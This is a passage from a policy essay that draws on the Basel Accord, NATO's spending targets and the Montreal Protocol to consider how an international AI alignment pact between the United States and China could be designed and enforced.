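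The accord set minimum capital at 8 per cent of a bank's risk-weighted assets, to be met by the end of 1992. Safer assets had lower weights and so needed less capital.

| What the bank holds | Risk weight | Capital needed for 100 million dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds of a rich country's government | 0% | None |
| Loan to a bank in a rich country | 20% | 1.6 million |
| Home mortgages | 50% | 4 million |
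| Loan to a private company | 100% | 8 million |

In September 1993 the Basel Committee confirmed that its members' international banks met the minimum, according to *History of the Basel Committee*, published by the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the committee. By the late 1990s more than 100 countries had adopted the accord, although Quillin points out that it had no enforcement mechanism.

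### How banks kept the ratio and the risk

The weights were so crude that a loan to a solid multinational and a loan to a struggling property developer both needed 8 per cent capital, though the developer paid more interest. A bank could sell the safe loan, lend the money to a second developer, and report the same capital ratio with much more risk. Banks also promised customers credit for 364 days at a time, because a promise of up to a year needed no capital and a longer one did. Banks could do both without reporting anything false, whereas a firm that relabels office costs as research has to misdescribe them.

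In 2004 the committee tried to match capital more closely to risk, partly by letting large banks use their own models to measure that risk. During the financial crisis that began in 2007, many people stopped believing the ratios banks reported. According to the BIS history, the committee's own studies found "a worrying degree of variability" in how banks calculated them. The committee then added a second minimum, which compares capital with everything a bank holds, regardless of risk weights. It also limited how far a bank's own model could reduce its required capital, and had members review each other's rules.

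Japan's share prices fell by more than 60 per cent between the end of 1989 and August 1992, and much of the capital that its banks had fought to have counted disappeared as their bad loans grew. In 1998 the government let banks value their shares at the price they had paid for them. Tamura concludes that Japan fell short of the spirit of the accord throughout the 1990s, partly because its regulators were unwilling to be strict. An alignment pact would have the same weakness if each government checked only its own developers, because it would want them to pass.

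### Stability or advantage

The Basel Committee said it wanted both a more stable banking system and fairer competition. Scholars disagree about which mattered more. Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, argue that American politicians wanted to solve a domestic problem and designed the accord to shift income from Japanese banks to American ones. Governments agreed only after the United States used its power over financial markets to make the existing arrangements impossible to keep.

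Ethan Kapstein, another political scientist, describes regulators who wanted a stable system but did not want to handicap their own banks. Tamura accepts much of this and adds that Japan was not simply a victim. Its finance ministry had issued capital guidelines in 1986 that the banks did not follow, and foreign pressure helped it impose a stricter rule.

The sequence of events partly supports Oatley and Nabors, because American regulators sought a foreign agreement when their own banks resisted. But the regulators already wanted banks to hold more capital, and they could have satisfied the banks more easily by dropping the idea. So competition explains why the rule had to be international better than it explains why anyone wanted a rule.

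For AI, this suggests that a domestic law on alignment investment could create support for an international one, because developers bound by the law would want their foreign rivals bound too. The Chinese government might then suspect, as Japanese bankers did, that the Americans were trying to slow a competitor.

### NATO's 2 per cent

NATO has relied on a spending target with no formal penalty for missing it. In 2006 its defence ministers agreed that each member should spend 2 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) on defence. Most members ignored the guideline. In 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, national leaders adopted the same figure at a summit in Wales and gave members that fell short a decade to move towards it.

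Three NATO members met the defence spending target in 2014. Fewer than ten of the 30 met it in 2022, when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. About 20 of 32 met it in 2024, and by NATO's figures all of them did in 2025. European members and Canada together spent 106 per cent more on defence in 2025 than in 2014, after adjusting for inflation.

NATO uses one definition of military spending for all members, which makes their figures comparable. It counts soldiers' pensions but excludes civil defence and payments for war damage. Governments still have some freedom in what they report. Britain met NATO's spending target in 2015 partly by counting war pensions and other permitted items that it had previously left out.

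In June 2025 NATO members set a new target of spending 5 per cent of GDP on defence and security by 2035. The Brussels Times' *Big rise in defence spending by NATO members in 2025* explains that 3.5 per cent is for core defence and 1.5 per cent for broader defence and security. The 1.5 per cent can include roads and ports that an army might use, computer security, and civil defence, which the core definition excludes. Some Italian politicians suggested counting a planned bridge to Sicily that would cost 13.5 billion euros. A country that already spends 1.5 per cent of GDP on such things could meet this part of the target without spending more.

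It is hard to say how much the pledge itself raised spending, because the members made it in response to Russia. Timing and geography both suggest that the threat mattered more. Sixteen years after ministers first agreed on 2 per cent, most members still fell short, and the largest increases came after the invasion. The news site Defence Matters reports that Poland, Lithuania and Latvia, which all border Russia, were the only members above 3.5 per cent in 2025.

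The target probably did affect countries that felt less threatened. Spain, Portugal, Canada, Belgium and Albania all reported exactly 2 per cent, which would be a strange coincidence if each had simply worked out what its own defence required. Some of this may be due to the United States, since Trump had hinted that it might leave the alliance. AFP's *NATO says defense spending rose 20 percent last year* (2026) attributes the 5 per cent target to his pressure. In June 2026 his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, criticised members with no "credible path" to the new target and announced a six-month review of American forces, according to CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?*

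NATO's members want each other to be strong, whereas the United States and China would be rivals in an alignment pact. The danger they share is their own technology. A serious AI accident might increase alignment investment, as the invasion of Ukraine increased military spending, but only if both governments believed that such an accident could happen to them.

### How the Montreal Protocol made joining worthwhile

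The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required its members to cut their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). These chemicals, used in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. A country benefits from a healthy ozone layer even if it keeps using CFCs, so each is tempted to let others pay for the cuts.

In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, the economist Scott Barrett uses the protocol to explain how a treaty can overcome this temptation. No higher authority can make a state join a treaty, and a member can usually leave after giving notice. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning its own terms make states want to join and comply.

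Barrett considers it harder to get states to join an agreement than to get members to comply with it. The worst a member can do is behave as if it had never joined, so if members can credibly threaten a penalty large enough to stop a state from staying out, they can also deter it from cheating. This reasoning depends on members detecting a breach, which is much less certain for alignment research than for chemical factories.

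Members also have to be willing to impose the penalty. Severe penalties often hurt the states that impose them, so other states may not believe the threat. Barrett concludes that cooperation is often hardest to achieve when it would do the most good, because it then takes a stiff penalty to keep a state from leaving the work to others.

The Montreal Protocol penalized non-members by banning members from trading CFCs with them. Members also threatened to stop importing goods made with CFCs, but never had to. Barrett thinks the threat was credible mainly because of leakage, the movement of production to countries outside the treaty. If members cut production and non-members did not, members would lose business and do little for the ozone layer. Restricting trade with non-members protected members from both outcomes.

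Such a ban can spread a treaty because each country that joins makes staying out more expensive for the rest. In a made-up example, giving up CFCs costs a country 10 units, and staying out costs it 0.25 units in lost trade for every 1 per cent of the world market that members hold. The country gains by joining once members hold more than 40 per cent of the market. If members also pay 6 units towards its costs, that threshold falls to 16 per cent.

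India had planned to expand its CFC production and at first refused to join the Montreal Protocol. It signed in 1992, when its potential export market was shrinking and members were offering money to help it change, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. Barrett adds that payments made the trade threat fairer to poorer countries. But payments do not remove the problem of enforcement, because somebody has to make sure that rich countries pay. When Russia threatened not to comply, members hinted that they would restrict its trade, which was enough to make it comply.

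Complying with the treaty also became cheaper. In 1987 companies had no obvious replacement for many uses of CFCs and expected any replacement to be expensive. The prospect of a guaranteed market gave them a reason to develop replacements. The Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* credits financial aid and a panel of technical experts with lowering costs further. Members had first agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, but rich countries ended almost all production by 1996.

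The same approach would be difficult to apply to climate change. Almost every product involves some greenhouse gas emissions, and customs officers cannot work out the amount for each one. Barrett criticises the negotiators of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol for concentrating on targets before asking what they could enforce.

### When high compliance means little

States keep most of the treaties they sign. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, warn that this does not prove treaties work. They imagine a school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals. She counts about as many wrong notes at its concerts as at those of a rival district that made no cuts, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments can likewise choose treaties that require little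 more than they had already planned to do.

Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as the change it requires from what states would have done without it. In their example, two states each start with tariffs of 100 per cent. If a treaty cuts tariffs by 5 per cent, the threat of returning to the old tariffs for two periods is enough to deter cheating. As the cuts become larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even the threat of never cooperating again cannot deter cheating if the cut is more than about 37 per cent.

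By this standard, they judge the original Montreal Protocol shallow, because most of the reductions in CFCs came before states ratified it. They quote an earlier paper in which Barrett himself doubted that the protocol had achieved much more than countries would have alone. The complete phase-out that followed is better evidence that the treaty changed behaviour, although cheaper substitutes also contributed.

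For most of the history of international whaling limits, treaty members set them at roughly what the industry wanted to catch, so nearly perfect compliance saved few whales, as Raustiala (2000) explains in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*. He adds that a demanding treaty can do a lot of good even if members often miss its targets.

In *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Downs (1998) found that deeper environmental agreements tended to have stronger enforcement, with a correlation of 0.74 (1 is a perfect match). This fits the theory but does not prove that enforcement made the depth possible, because states that care most about a problem might insist on both depth and enforcement.

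The main targets of the criticism were the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, who had set out their position in *On compliance* in 1993. They argue that states usually break treaties because the text is unclear, because they lack the officials or money to carry it out, or because circumstances change. In those cases, they think openness, technical help and negotiation work better than punishment. They respond to calls for stronger penalties by arguing that sanctions are costly, that only powerful states can impose them, and that retaliation over a minor breach can destroy cooperation worth far more.

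Downs and colleagues reply with the example of oil tankers. From 1954 to 1978 an international agreement limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but ships released three to 30 times the legal amount. Governments then required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water, so that it would not mix with oil. The tanks were expensive, but almost every owner complied. Inspectors could see whether a ship had them, and a ship without the right certificate could be stuck in port at a cost of about $20,000 a day.

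Each side is probably right about different breaches. A government with too few trained auditors needs help, and threatening it would achieve little. But a state that hides its best researchers in a capability project understands the treaty and is breaking it deliberately.

### What an alignment pact could borrow

The tanker rule required equipment that inspectors could see, such as ballast tanks, and an AI pact could do the same. It could oblige developers to install systems that record how they use their chips, and to give outside auditors access before a release. Governments could keep a company's products off their markets until it complied. Compliance would not prove that the company's alignment research was good.

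The Basel Committee's experience suggests that a pact should set a simple minimum alongside any detailed one. If a pact gave more credit for some kinds of alignment work than for others, developers would look for the cheapest way to earn credit. A simple minimum, set as a share of all their compute, would limit how much they could gain by doing so. NATO's experience suggests that a pact should use one definition of what counts and should not add a broad category to make the total look larger.

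How well trade penalties work depends on who controls what other states need. The United States and its partners control most of the supply of advanced chips, and could sell them only to countries whose developers met the pact's requirements. That would give most countries a strong reason to join, but China a weaker one, because the United States already withholds its best chips from China, which is learning to make its own.

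The United States could instead offer China chips as a reward, much as members of the Montreal Protocol offered money. But a cautious leader would then be giving its rival the means to catch up. China would also have to believe that the supply would continue, even though the United States has repeatedly changed its chip export rules in recent years.

No country can use advanced chips to put similar pressure on the United States. China refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals that electronics manufacturers need, and it restricted exports of them in 2025. It could threaten to do so again, but new restrictions would hurt many industries unrelated to AI, and the United States could retaliate. Barrett's doubts about punishments that also hurt the country imposing them apply to both countries.

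The European Union has a different kind of power, because American developers want to sell to its customers. Japanese banks accepted the Basel Accord largely to keep operating in New York and London, and the EU could similarly require developers to meet alignment requirements before selling in its market. The threat to exclude them might be credible, since European developers under the same requirements would not want to compete with less careful foreign ones. But such a condition, like the EU's AI Act, would not constrain developers that can do without European customers. Border controls also cannot stop a model whose weights anyone can download, which is true of several leading Chinese models.

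The two largest AI powers could therefore bring in most other countries more easily than anyone could make those two keep their commitments. Being only two gives them one advantage in cooperating with each other. Barrett finds that when members can renegotiate a treaty after a breach, full cooperation may be impossible among three or more states, even patient ones, but this difficulty does not arise in the same way between two.

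States negotiating a pact would also have to decide how much safety research to require. If the pact required 6 per cent of research compute, Anthropic could have complied in July 2026 without changing anything. If it required a third, it would be deep in Downs and colleagues' sense, meaning that members would have to do much more than they would have done without it, and it would need penalties to match. The Montreal Protocol's members started with modest cuts and made them stricter, which let them learn what the changes would cost. Rich countries gave up CFCs nine years after signing the protocol, but in Gan's example, a rival catches up twelve months after the leading state halts its AI research.
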